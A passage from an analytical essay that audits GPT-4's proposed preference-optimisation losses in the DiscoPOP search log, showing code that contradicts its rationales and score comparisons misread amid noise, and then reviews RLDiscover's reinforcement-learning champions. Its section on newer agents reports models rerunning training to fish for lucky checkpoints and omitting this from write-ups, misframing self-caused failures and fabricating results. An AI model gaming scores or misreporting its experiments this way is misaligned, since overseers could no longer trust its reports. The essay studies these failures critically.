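Training therefore first pushes the model in the wrong direction, because the loss falls when the model favours the rejected answer slightly more than the reference model does. For two answers of 200 tokens, changing each token's probability by only about 1% is enough to reach ρ = −4. A model that learned the preferences properly would have a higher loss than it started with (0.863 at ρ = 20, compared with 0.693 at the start).

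This version passed the unit tests and scored 6.425, the lowest score in the log. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing "may not align well with the objective of RLHF" and did not return to the idea in its eight remaining proposals. But the training run did not use label smoothing, so the score is not evidence about it. Lu and colleagues also report a separate search for image classification losses, in which GPT-4 began with label smoothing and found losses that beat the standard one. Smoothing might still have failed on preference data, since the task is different, but a correct version was worth testing.

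The false lesson changed the search. GPT-4 wrote that it would try a different direction, which led to the decaying weights and then to PADLL, the best scorer in the log, so the bug may have helped in this run.

Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA use language models to design algorithms for wireless receivers. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, they warn that a search may discard an idea for poor performance when no program ever implemented it. In their system, a language model reads each finished program and judges whether it follows the assigned idea, answering "yes", "partial" or "no" regardless of the program's score. Later prompts always include the programs with the best trade-offs between performance and complexity, but otherwise only a "yes" program can represent its idea. The system also gives each idea to several workers, so that one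 bad implementation is less likely to get the idea discarded. Aït Aoudia and colleagues observed that GPT-5.5 strayed from its assigned idea less often than smaller open models did, which suggests that better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Checking the rationale against the code matters even more for searches that keep the written idea and treat the code as a test of it. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a search for route planning and similar problems. A language model writes a design principle, turns it into code, and uses the code's score to judge the principle. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that the code embodies the principle it was written for, an assumption that GPT-4's label-smoothing code violates.

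Correct implementations of the same idea can score differently. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had language models write many independent programs from the same description of a method for classifying tabular data. Among programs that a model judge considered faithful to the description, the standard deviation of accuracy was typically about one percentage point. The programs that did well in development beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points in the two main set-ups, while fresh programs written from the same descriptions beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of this gap. Still, a single program's score is weak evidence about the idea behind it, and GPT-4 had only one score for each of its ideas.

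A missing minus sign is also easy to overlook. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares two route-planning programs that differ only in whether they call `argmin` or `argmax`. One always goes to the nearest city and the other to the farthest, yet two common measures of code structure rate them as identical. Running a loss function at ρ = 0 and ρ = 20 is enough to expose the missing sign.

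### Other losses that work against their rationales

The focal loss comes from object detection, where it gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. GPT-4 wanted the same for preference pairs:

```
loss = (1 - sigmoid(rho)) ** 2 * -log(sigmoid(beta * rho))
```

The original focal loss uses the same quantity in both factors. In this code, the weight uses ρ and the logistic loss uses βρ, so the weight drops steeply around ρ = 0 and training can reduce the loss mainly by reducing the weight. The loss has a slope of −0.18 at ρ = 0 but only −0.037 at ρ = −20. Borderline pairs therefore produce a gradient almost five times as large as badly wrong pairs do, and pairs beyond ρ = 5 produce hardly any. With βρ in both factors, the slopes would be −0.015 and −0.038, so badly wrong pairs would produce the larger gradient, as the rationale describes.

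The code for the certainty-scaled loss does what GPT-4 said it would, but the idea itself is flawed. The code scales the logistic loss by the absolute difference between the trained model and the reference model. The two models are identical when training starts, so the scale and the loss are both zero for every pair. Neither the scale nor the logistic loss can be negative, so the scaled loss is already at its minimum. Its slope is also zero, because PyTorch sets the slope of the absolute value to zero at zero.

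The code multiplies a positive loss by the distance from the reference model, so any movement away from that model raises the product above 0, and training pulls the model back to where it started. For example, if the trained model rates both answers equally and then raises the log-probability of the preferred one by 1, the loss goes from 0 to 0.33, although the model has moved in the right direction. The logistic factor also leaves out the reference model and uses `pol` in place of `rho`. This loss scored 7.331, the second-lowest result in the log.

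One loss that never reached training would have had no slope anywhere. GPT-4 based it on triplet losses, which pull an item towards a good example and away from a bad one. The revised version contains these lines:

```
positive = policy_pref - ref_pref
negative = policy_pref - ref_rej
triplet  = relu(positive - negative + 0.1)
```

In the third line, `policy_pref` cancels, leaving `ref_rej - ref_pref + 0.1`. The reference model never changes, so the loss does not depend on the trained model. The unit test rejected this code for returning an average, the same formatting mistake as in the first label-smoothing attempt. If the code had not taken the average, a test that checked only the output format would have accepted it. The loop would then have completed a full training run with no training signal and recorded the result as the score of a triplet loss.

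The next idea was a margin to "reinforce" the separation between the two answers. To demand more separation, a loss has to subtract the margin from `d_pref` and add it to `d_rej`. GPT-4's code does the opposite, which makes the loss slightly easier to satisfy. After multiplication by β, each margin is only 0.005, so the wrong sign hardly matters. The important change is one that the rationale doesn't discuss. Instead of one logistic loss on ρ, the code adds a separate loss for each answer:

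```
loss = -log(sigmoid(beta * (d_pref + 0.1))) - log(sigmoid(-beta * (d_rej - 0.1)))
```

In one case, the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 8 and the rejected answer's falls by 12. In another, they fall by 10 and 30. DPO's loss is 0.313 in both cases because ρ is 20 in both. The new loss is 0.95 in the first case and 1.17 in the second, so it is lower when the preferred answer becomes more likely. Favouring that outcome might be a sensible thing to test. But after a score of 7.525, GPT-4 wrote that a static margin had not helped, although the margin had barely affected the run.

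The adaptive margin also differs from its description. GPT-4 proposed a margin proportional to the absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities, but the code subtracts one absolute value from another:

```
margin = abs(pol) - abs(ref)
loss   = -log(sigmoid(beta * (rho - margin)))
```

If the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, `pol` is positive and cancels against `abs(pol)`, so the loss has zero slope for that pair, however small the model's preference is. If the model gives the preferred answer the lower probability, the slope at the start of training is −0.05, twice DPO's. The loss does penalize mistakes more, as the rationale says, but the model learns nothing from the pairs it already ranks correctly. As with PFL, differences in answer length can determine which pairs it ranks correctly.

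The description would not have worked much better if GPT-4 had followed it literally. When ρ is positive, a margin of |ρ| grows as fast as ρ, so the pair would stop contributing to the gradient. A formula in the "thought" entry would have made both problems easier to see. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark for gaps in written research ideas, provides some evidence that resolving a gap in the description can make the code follow the intended method more faithfully.

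### PADLL's rationale fits its code

The Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL) is the only one of the seven losses that beat DPO whose rationale appears in the log. GPT-4 proposed giving less weight to choices "heavily mismatched with the reference", on the hypothesis that they could be outliers or errors. The code is:

```
weight = 0.9 * (1 - 0.5 * (rho < 0))
loss   = weight * -log(sigmoid(beta * rho))
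```

The weight is 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive and 0.45 when it is negative. Pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way therefore count half as much, which matches the stated rationale. A pair at ρ = −20 has a gradient 2.7 times as large as a pair at ρ = 20 under DPO, but only 1.4 times as large under PADLL. When ρ is within about 14 units of zero, a pair with negative ρ has a smaller gradient under PADLL than a pair with positive ρ of the same size.

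Some of the wording is less accurate. The rationale refers to heavy mismatches, but a pair at ρ = −0.01 gets the same discount as one at ρ = −50. `mismatch_penalty` reduces the loss, so it is a discount, not a penalty. Despite the name, nothing decays, because the weight doesn't depend on time or on a pair's position in the batch. The factor of 0.9 applies to all pairs and has little effect with AdamW.

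With this code, the reported loss can also rise while the model is learning what it should, which could confuse someone watching a training run. When ρ rises past zero, the model has improved on that pair, but the weight doubles and the loss jumps from 0.312 to 0.624. The jump does not affect training, because the slope is negative on both sides of it.

Even when the code matches the rationale, the hypothesis about the data may be false. Earlier in the same run, GPT-4 argued for the focal loss by claiming that hard examples deserve more weight, but for PADLL it argued that they deserve less. Both arguments sound reasonable. One way to test whether PADLL's discount protects against labeling errors would be to train on pairs with deliberately swapped labels.

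GPT-4 then added a margin of 0.2 to PADLL so that correct but hesitant pairs would also get less weight. This extends the halved weight only to pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2. Every pair is in that range at the very start of training, when scaling all the weights by the same factor makes little difference. Few pairs are in it later, because a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to a change of only 0.05% per token for answers of 200 tokens. The new version scored 0.33 lower than PADLL, which the margin can hardly explain.

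The printed log contains no rationale for LRML. The README in Lu and colleagues' code repository explains how to launch a new search but mentions no saved log from the original one. A new search would produce new proposals, so it could not recover GPT-4's original rationale. A reader can check only the name and the comments in the code.

### Four kinds of result

The 14 scored proposals fall into four groups:

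| Result | Proposals | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Combined, scaled combined, squared, PADLL | The slopes have the pattern that the rationale describes |
| Relabelled known change | Temperature | The values equal those of a known loss with another setting |
| Inert component | Margin, decaying weights, PADLL with margin | Removing the component hardly changes the values |
| Wrong implementation | Adaptive margin, annealed, focal, label smoothing, reinforced margin, certainty-scaled | The slopes contradict the rationale |

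Some cases are hard to classify. The certainty-scaled code follows its recipe but defeats its purpose, and the reinforced margin is both inert and reversed. Even with generous judgments, fewer than half of the rationales describe what their code does to training. Sakana AI's praise for the accuracy of GPT-4's names is hard to reconcile with losses called "annealed", "corrected label smoothed" and "reinforced margin".

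The GPT-4 example is a single log from an old model, but mismatches also turn up in newer and larger systems. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined code repositories that AI research agents had produced together with written reports. They could audit only 96 of 188 repositories, mainly because most of the others depended on a dataset or trained model that was unavailable. Their list of possible mismatches includes components that run but whose main steps differ substantially from the description, as with GPT-4's label smoothing, and components that the code defines but never uses. The list doesn't include known changes presented under new names, because reports of those changes agree with the code, and finding them requires knowledge of earlier methods.

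Language models can do part of this checking. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific papers and their code, tests whether models can list the discrepancies between the two. It also tests them with the code alone, to identify which discrepancies they can infer from comments or prior knowledge without the paper. A reviewer of proposed losses could similarly have one model describe the code without seeing the rationale, then have a second model compare that description with the rationale.

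Rerunning the code can't replace this comparison. Shen and colleagues point out that an experiment can reproduce the reported numbers and still deviate from the method the report describes.

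## Checking the rationale against the recorded scores

GPT-4 begins most of the "thought" entries in the DiscoPOP run log by judging the previous proposal and drawing a lesson from it. These are the easiest parts of a rationale to check, because the scores are in the same log. A reader can look up the two scores that GPT-4 compares, consider whether the difference could be due to chance, and see whether anything besides the score supports the lesson.

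### Two false comparisons

GPT-4's first proposal, the margin loss, scored 7.709. GPT-4 then wrote that this loss "outperformed the hinge and ipo losses" but did not surpass DPO. The claim about DPO is correct, but the hinge loss had scored 7.881 and IPO 7.84, both higher than the margin loss. Of the four known losses in the opening prompt, the margin loss beat only KTO, which scored 7.603.

Two proposals later, the sum of the logistic and hinge losses scored 7.7375. GPT-4 wrote that the sum had "slightly outperformed the baseline logistic log loss", which is DPO's loss, but DPO had scored 0.15 higher, at 7.8875. The claim would be true of the margin loss, so GPT-4 may have confused the two losses.

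Other verdicts are harder to check, because they mention an "improvement" without naming what they compare. GPT-4 judged seven of its proposals favourably:

| Proposal | Score | Change from the previous score | Difference from DPO | GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7.709 | – | −0.178 | Beat hinge and IPO |
| Combined | 7.738 | +0.219 | −0.150 | Slightly beat DPO |
| Scaled combined | 7.856 | +0.119 | −0.031 | Balancing the two parts helps |
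| Focal | 7.841 | +0.240 | −0.047 | Prioritising hard examples has some merit |
| Temperature | 7.869 | +0.028 | −0.019 | A positive impact |
| Decaying weights | 7.872 | +1.447 | −0.016 | Emphasising recent samples can help |
| PADLL | 7.941 | +0.069 | +0.053 | Adjusting for correctness is promising |

Only PADLL scored above DPO. GPT-4's other verdicts make more sense as comparisons with the previous score. After the first proposal, the six proposals it judged favourably had all scored higher than the one before, and the six it judged unfavourably had all scored lower. GPT-4 seems to have used the previous score as its baseline, although it had DPO's score from the start. The previous score is a poor baseline because almost any result looks like an improvement after a low one. The focal loss, for example, followed the squared loss, which had scored only 7.601.

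GPT-4 wrote that the decaying weights gave a "slight increase in fitness". The rise from the broken label-smoothing loss was not slight, so the comparison may be with the temperature loss before it. Those two scores differ by 0.003, which is equivalent to half a point on one of the 160 answers.

### How much a score changes by chance

Lu and colleagues give no standard errors for the search scores, but a reader can estimate the noise from near-replicates, which are proposals so close to a known loss that a difference in score is mostly noise. The margin loss, whose margin shrinks to 0.005, and the decaying weights are the log's two near-replicates of DPO. Lu and colleagues also scored two models trained with DPO itself, one of their own and one that Hugging Face had published.

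| Model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO, Lu and colleagues | 7.888 |
| Decaying weights | 7.872 |
| DPO, Hugging Face | 7.810 |
| Margin | 7.709 |

The margin loss scored an average of 0.18 points lower than DPO, or 28.5 points in total over the 160 answers. A shift of 0.005 is very unlikely to have caused that difference. Small numerical differences can grow during training, the trained model samples its answers at random, and GPT-4 may grade similar answers differently.

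The four scores have a mean of 7.82 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. The difference between two single runs has a larger standard deviation, 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. PADLL's gain over DPO was 0.053, less than half of that. If the two losses were equally good, PADLL would still lead by at least 0.053 in about a third of comparisons.

This estimate is rough. With only four values, and assuming normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 0.05 to 0.30. Hugging Face trained one of the models elsewhere, so its score could differ partly because of software or hardware. Without the margin run, the estimate falls to 0.04, but a typical difference between two runs would still be about 0.06, slightly more than PADLL's gain.

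Another pair of scores in the log suggests more noise. PADLL scored 7.941, and a nearly identical loss with a margin of 0.2 scored 7.613. A gap of 0.33 would be very unusual with a standard deviation of 0.08. Either the margin has an effect that isn't apparent from the code, or scores vary more than the four DPO values suggest. Pooling this pair with those four raises the estimated standard deviation to about 0.14.

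The scores can still identify bad losses. GPT-4's label-smoothing code scored 1.46 below DPO, and the certainty-scaled loss scored 0.56 below it. Both gaps would stand out even with the larger estimate. The focal, scaled combined, temperature, decaying weights and PADLL losses are within 0.06 of DPO, so one run of each isn't enough to rank them.

The search also chose its winners from about 100 proposals, which favours lucky runs. If just ten of the proposals were as good as DPO, then with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of ten single runs would on average score about 0.12 above DPO's true level. The winner, DBAQL, scored 7.978, only 0.09 above DPO's recorded score.

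Small irregularities in the grading also matter when scores are this close. The squared loss has a recorded score of 7.60062893081761, while every other score in the log ends after six decimals or fewer. An average of 160 whole or half grades can't have that many decimals, but 1,208.5 divided by 159 gives this score, so one grade was probably missing. Depending on that grade, the full average would be between 7.55 and 7.62, a range wider than PADLL's lead over DPO.

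### How unsupported lessons build up

GPT-4 explained nearly every score it received, including differences that were probably noise, and then used the explanation to design the next loss. The second half of the log shows where this led:

1. The decaying weights scored 7.872. GPT-4 concluded that emphasising recent samples can help, although the score was below DPO's and the code did not emphasise recent samples.
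2. GPT-4 made the "decay" depend on each pair, which gave PADLL and the best score in the log.
3. It added a margin, and the score fell to 7.613. GPT-4 wrote that the margin may have been "too punitive" on correct predictions near the boundary. After multiplication by β, the margin was 0.01.
4. After two failed attempts at a triplet loss, it tried another margin, which scored 7.525.
5. GPT-4 then decided to stop "introducing margins or applying decays" and tried the certainty-scaled loss, which scored 7.331.

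The last decision was to abandon the family that included PADLL. The only evidence against the family was the low score of PADLL's near-replicate, which GPT-4 had attributed to the margin. A second run of PADLL would have helped show whether luck explained PADLL's high score, its near-replicate's low score, or both.

The first false comparison may also have influenced GPT-4's later proposals, since margins would have been worth pursuing if the margin loss had really beaten two established losses. GPT-4 used margins in three more scored proposals. Each scored lower than the proposal before it, and two of the three margins were too small to matter.

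Feedback can still help. Lu and colleagues ran their search for image classification losses with and without giving GPT-4 the scores. Without them, it found worse losses and could not refine its ideas. Accuracy on a large set of images is probably a less noisy measure than grades on 160 answers, so GPT-4 may have drawn better lessons from it.

### Search scores and held-out results

A loss that does well on the search benchmark through luck, or because it suits that benchmark, should lose its advantage on a held-out task, which the discovery loop did not use for ranking. The table lists DPO and the seven discovered losses in order of search score within each group, with standard errors after the ± sign. AlpacaEval wins are against GPT-4's answers, and summary wins are against summaries that people had chosen. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

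| Loss | Search score | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Summary wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, Hugging Face | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
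| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

DBAQL led the search but did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, while LRML, sixth in the search, did better than DPO. PFL beat DPO in the search by two grade points over 160 answers but came last in all three held-out columns.

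A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. Across the seven discovered losses, the search score has a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the AlpacaEval win rate, 0.14 with the length-controlled win rate, and 0.00 with the summary win rate. With seven items, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. The AlpacaEval and summary win rates correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.68, even though the summaries came from separately trained models. This suggests that some losses really are better than others and that the search score did little to identify them among the top seven.

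The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the search score, because the search had already selected all seven losses and their scores differ by only 0.078, about one standard deviation of the noise. The score would probably predict held-out results better over all 100 proposals, because it would separate the failures from the rest. But KTO, which scored lowest among the four known losses, had a win rate of 12.57% (± 1.00) on AlpacaEval, slightly higher than DPO's.

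LRML leads DPO by 1.98 points on AlpacaEval. If the two scores' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the lead is about 1.4 standard errors. Both models answered the same questions, so the actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller. LRML leads Hugging Face's DPO model by 1.2 points, but by only 0.05 on the length-controlled rate.

Those standard errors cover the variation between questions for one trained model, but not the variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues also compared each model with the one it was trained from. On the length-controlled version of this test, LRML won 65.18% of comparisons, PADLL 64.14% and AQFL 64.41%, with standard errors of about 0.3. Lu and colleagues consider LRML's lead the only significant difference among these three. But the two DPO models won 63.34% and 59.88%, a gap of almost 3.5 points between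 models trained with the same loss. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams trained them, but LRML's lead of about one point is too small to establish from one training run. DBAQL won only 54.40%, so its poor result is harder to attribute to chance.

### How well newer agents read their results

A current model would be less likely than GPT-4 to rank 7.709 above 7.881. But interpreting an experiment is harder than comparing two numbers, and recent systems still make serious mistakes.

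The closest parallel to the DiscoPOP search is an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. The benchmark was the gain from a technique that human researchers had published and neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

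Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect. Transcripts show that Fable 5 and Sol recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, whereas GPT-4's false comparisons look like careless reading. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour by Fable 5 and Sol.

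Another Epoch AI test produced an error much like GPT-4's lesson about label smoothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much they could write, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

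*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found the same problem. It examined three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and identified experimental rigour as their main weakness. The agents routinely failed to plan, carry out and faithfully report experiments, and they fabricated some results. A discovery loop also needs a model that improves with feedback. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* found little sign of this when models repeatedly played a complex board game, though that is only a distant proxy for designing losses.

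Some evidence is more favourable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Noticing that a run has gone wrong is useful in a discovery loop, but it is easier than explaining why one loss beat another. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and predicted the outcomes. Their forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, so a model's predictions before a test can be somewhat informative. The agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve the forecasts.

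### Fixed baselines, repeated runs and held-out tasks

A more detailed message after each run could have prevented some of GPT-4's mistakes. For the focal loss, it would have given the score of 7.84, DPO's average score over several runs, the spread of those runs, and the difference between the two scores. These figures could have shown that the focal loss was indistinguishable from DPO. The program should calculate the difference, since GPT-4 got simple comparisons wrong.

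The 100 proposals took about 50 hours of training at 30 minutes a run, and ten extra runs of the DPO baseline would have added only five. Those runs would also have given a direct estimate of the noise, in place of the rough one from near-replicates. Repeating every proposal would take much longer, so a search can reserve repeats for the most promising candidates. Sygkounas and colleagues already run each candidate 25 times, which makes a single lucky run less important.

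The repeats have to use new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and the final comparison should leave out the score that got a candidate selected. That score is likely to be too high, because candidates with lucky runs are more likely to be selected. The comparison must also include every repeat. Fable 5 and Sol repeated their runs to find a high score, but the best of ten runs reflects the spread of the scores more than the quality of the method.

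Lu and colleagues singled out LRML after seeing the held-out results, partly for its unusual shape, although PADLL had done slightly better on both AlpacaEval and the summaries. Because those results had influenced the choice, they were no longer an independent test of LRML. A final task that nobody looks at until after the choice would provide one.

The prompt can also allow the model to conclude nothing from a score. GPT-4 had to fill in a "thought" entry before every proposal, and its instructions didn't mention that a score might be too noisy to explain. A separate field for the reflection could require the model to state the baseline, the difference and the number of runs before any explanation, and could accept "no clear difference" as an answer. That answer would have been correct for most of the proposals that GPT-4 judged favourably.

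## Explanations that researchers worked out afterwards

Researchers who explain an objective after the search can compare programs from many searches and measure what happens during training. But they already know which objective did well, and GPT-4 also wrote its reflections after the results were available. The evidence for the researchers' explanations ranges from a correlation in one dataset to a mathematical proof.

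### LRML's dip and unreliable labels

Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip in the LRML loss could trap pairs with noisy or incorrect labels, which would make the model learn less from the raters' mistakes.

The researchers checked this on the film review data, in which a sentiment classifier had scored both reviews in each pair. About 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the bottom of the dip and the top of the hill next to it. The scores in these pairs differed by 0.981 points on average, compared with 3.9 points for the other pairs.

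A smaller gap does make a wrong label more likely. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, they would choose the lower-scoring review in about 27% of pairs with a gap of 0.981 and 2% of pairs with a gap of 3.9. But Lu and colleagues averaged the absolute gap, which doesn't show whether a label agrees with the classifier. Counting the pairs in which the "preferred" review had the lower score would measure wrong labels more directly.

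The published averages for the remaining pairs also seem to be in the wrong order:

| Position of the pair | Share of pairs | Average gap, as printed | Average gap, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the bottom of the dip | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Between the dip and the hilltop | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Beyond the hilltop | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |

The printed averages, weighted by the number of pairs, give 1.32 for the whole training set, but Lu and colleagues report 3.861. Swapping the printed averages gives exactly 3.861. If the swapped averages are correct, the pairs below the dip also have small gaps, and they outnumber the pairs between the dip and the hilltop by more than four to one.

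This suggests a simpler explanation. When two reviews are about equally positive, it may be hard to train the model to favour the right one, so ρ stays low. DPO has no dip, but it would probably also leave such pairs with a low ρ. The same table for a model trained with DPO would show whether the dip has any additional effect.

The interval may be wrong as well, because of the published mix-up between ρ and βρ. If Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs by βρ, their interval is 20 times as wide as the real distance from the dip to the hilltop.

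LRML's shape is also poorly suited to filtering out wrong labels. If the model learns from the other pairs that a label is wrong, ρ for that pair should become clearly negative. But the dip weakens the gradient only near its bottom. At ρ = −5, LRML's slope is already −0.025, about 90% of DPO's.

Even if the dip caught wrong labels, this would not explain why LRML scored well in the search, because the film review model was GPT-2, while the search scored a larger chat model. The correlation doesn't show that the chat model's answers would get worse without the dip. Lu and colleagues consider the dip helpful in one run, but they also blame it for the film review run that got stuck at β = 0.01.

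### Mechanisms that recur across searches

One search can succeed by luck, so a mechanism that appears in many searches seems like better evidence. Li and colleagues rely on this argument in their RLDiscover study. They ran searches for 26 pairings of a task with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC, PPO or DQN). They then read the code of each search's best program, which they call the champion, and recorded what it executes, without relying on the language model's comments.

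The most common change was to the critic's loss function. The critic is the part of an agent that predicts future rewards, and it usually learns by minimising its squared error. A robust loss grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large. For example, at an error of 10, half the squared error has a slope of 10, while the Huber loss, a common robust loss, with a threshold of 1 has a slope of 1. Li and colleagues found robust losses in 16 of 17 SAC champions, all five PPO champions and three of four DQN champions.

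They attribute this to how a critic learns. Its training targets depend partly on its own earlier predictions, which are unreliable early in training. With squared error, a few very wrong targets can dominate the updates, but a robust loss limits their influence.

This is plausible, but the Huber loss is also an old idea, which Li and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper on DQN. It probably appears many times in a language model's training data, and the model may propose it for that reason alone. If nine in ten proposals replaced the squared error with a robust loss, about 15 of 17 champions would contain one even if the change had no effect. Robust losses would have to be clearly more common in the champions than in the rejected programs to show that selection favoured them.

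The search procedure can also preserve changes that have no effect. When RLDiscover combines the best versions of the components, it keeps a new version as long as the score doesn't fall. After each later round, it adds short descriptions of the winners' distinctive mechanisms to the next prompt. A change with no effect in an early winner can therefore reappear in many later programs.

All four DQN champions contain code for combining the predictions of two critics, but the DQN training program supplies only one, so this code never runs. In three of the four, the language model's comments describe it as the main change. The code can't have raised the score, so it must recur because of the language model or the template it was editing.

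Another recurring mechanism changes how SAC combines its two critics. SAC normally uses the lower of their predictions, which protects against overestimates. In 12 of the 17 SAC champions, the code blends this lower value with a less cautious one, such as the average, and changes the blend during training. Champions for walking and running typically start with optimistic estimates and become more cautious, while those for robot arms and driving typically do the opposite. Li and colleagues say that early optimism encourages exploration in the first group and that the second group can use less cautious estimates as training becomes stable. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they would fit a change in either direction, which makes them hard to contradict.

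Searches without a language model avoid the problem of habit. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) built loss functions by randomly replacing operations in a program. The changes drew on no knowledge of the literature, although the researchers had chosen the available operations. Starting from random programs and scoring them on two tasks, the search rediscovered the standard DQN loss. With only one task, it found a version without the discount factor, the constant that makes later rewards count less, so which losses recur also depends on the test tasks.

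### How large and reliable the gains are

RLDiscover's champions had higher average returns than their starting programs on all 26 combinations, with median gains of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. Some of these averages combine very different runs. On a pick-and-place task for a robot arm, one champion scored 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9 with three random seeds, while its starting program scored 6.8, 9.8 and 3.9. The average rose 141-fold because of one run, and the other two were no better than the starting program's. Li and colleagues describe this result as a solution that "sometimes trains".

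The researchers repeated the search for nine of the SAC tasks, starting from stronger open-source programs. Robust losses appeared in these searches too, but the median gain was only 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread of the runs. If the squared error were a serious weakness of SAC, replacing it should have helped these programs more.

Li and colleagues write that robust losses were "better on 16/17 tasks", but that figure is the number of champions that contain a robust loss, not the number of tasks on which such a loss helps. Showing a benefit would require comparing the same program with and without the robust loss, and their ablations instead remove parts of the search procedure.

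The PPO champion for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, includes an entropy term with the wrong sign. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and such terms usually encourage exploration, but this one discourages it. The program still scored 84% higher than its starting point, so a large gain doesn't mean that every component helps.

### What the weak programs revealed

The SAC champion for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, improved on its starting program by only 1.4%. Li and colleagues read its code and found that three of the five components had not changed, including the squared-error critic loss. They concluded that the search had explored too little and that the task still had room for improvement. A new search from a stronger program raised the return from 4,075 to 5,189, a gain of 27.3%.

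Researchers could not have reached this diagnosis from the score alone, but the follow-up only partly confirms it. The gain was 1.34 times the combined spread of the runs, with three runs on each side of the comparison. The new search also started from a different implementation, so the two searches differed in more than the amount of exploration.

It is also unclear which Ant program kept the squared error. Li and colleagues say they counted mechanisms in the best champion for each task from either starting point. For Ant, that would be the program that gained 27.3%. Yet Ant's program is the only one of the 17 SAC champions without a robust loss. Either the count uses the weaker Ant program, or the stronger one did well with the squared error. In the second case, the unchanged critic loss did not hold the weaker program back.

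Li and colleagues also tested whether four SAC champions worked on other walking and running tasks. Each score below is the return divided by a fixed value for the task.

| Task for which the program evolved | Other tasks improved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

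Three of the programs clearly contain something useful beyond their original task. Li and colleagues transferred whole programs, so the test can't show which component is responsible. They also used their own starting programs as the baseline, and some of those were weak. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the best transferred program scored 0.49, while the unmodified open-source version of SAC scored 0.73. On Humanoid, however, a transferred program scored 0.99 and the open-source version scored 0.74.

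Li and colleagues attribute the Walker2d program's failures to its hard-coded step counts. They sensibly advise scheduling changes by the fraction of training completed, so that a program adapts to longer or shorter runs. But the step counts can't explain the failures in this test, because every training run lasted one million steps, and a change at step 100,000 came at the same moment as a change after 10% of training. Other fixed constants, which may suit the rewards of one task and not another, are a more likely cause. A later search replaced this Walker2d program with a better one, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the new program transfers.

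### A formula read off a neural network

Some earlier searches produced objectives in the form of neural networks, which researchers then had to interpret. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, trained a small network to serve as part of a reinforcement learning objective. The resulting algorithm outperformed PPO on tasks that the search had not used. To find out what the network had learned, they plotted the slope of the objective against its two basic inputs:

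- the ratio r between an action's new and old probability
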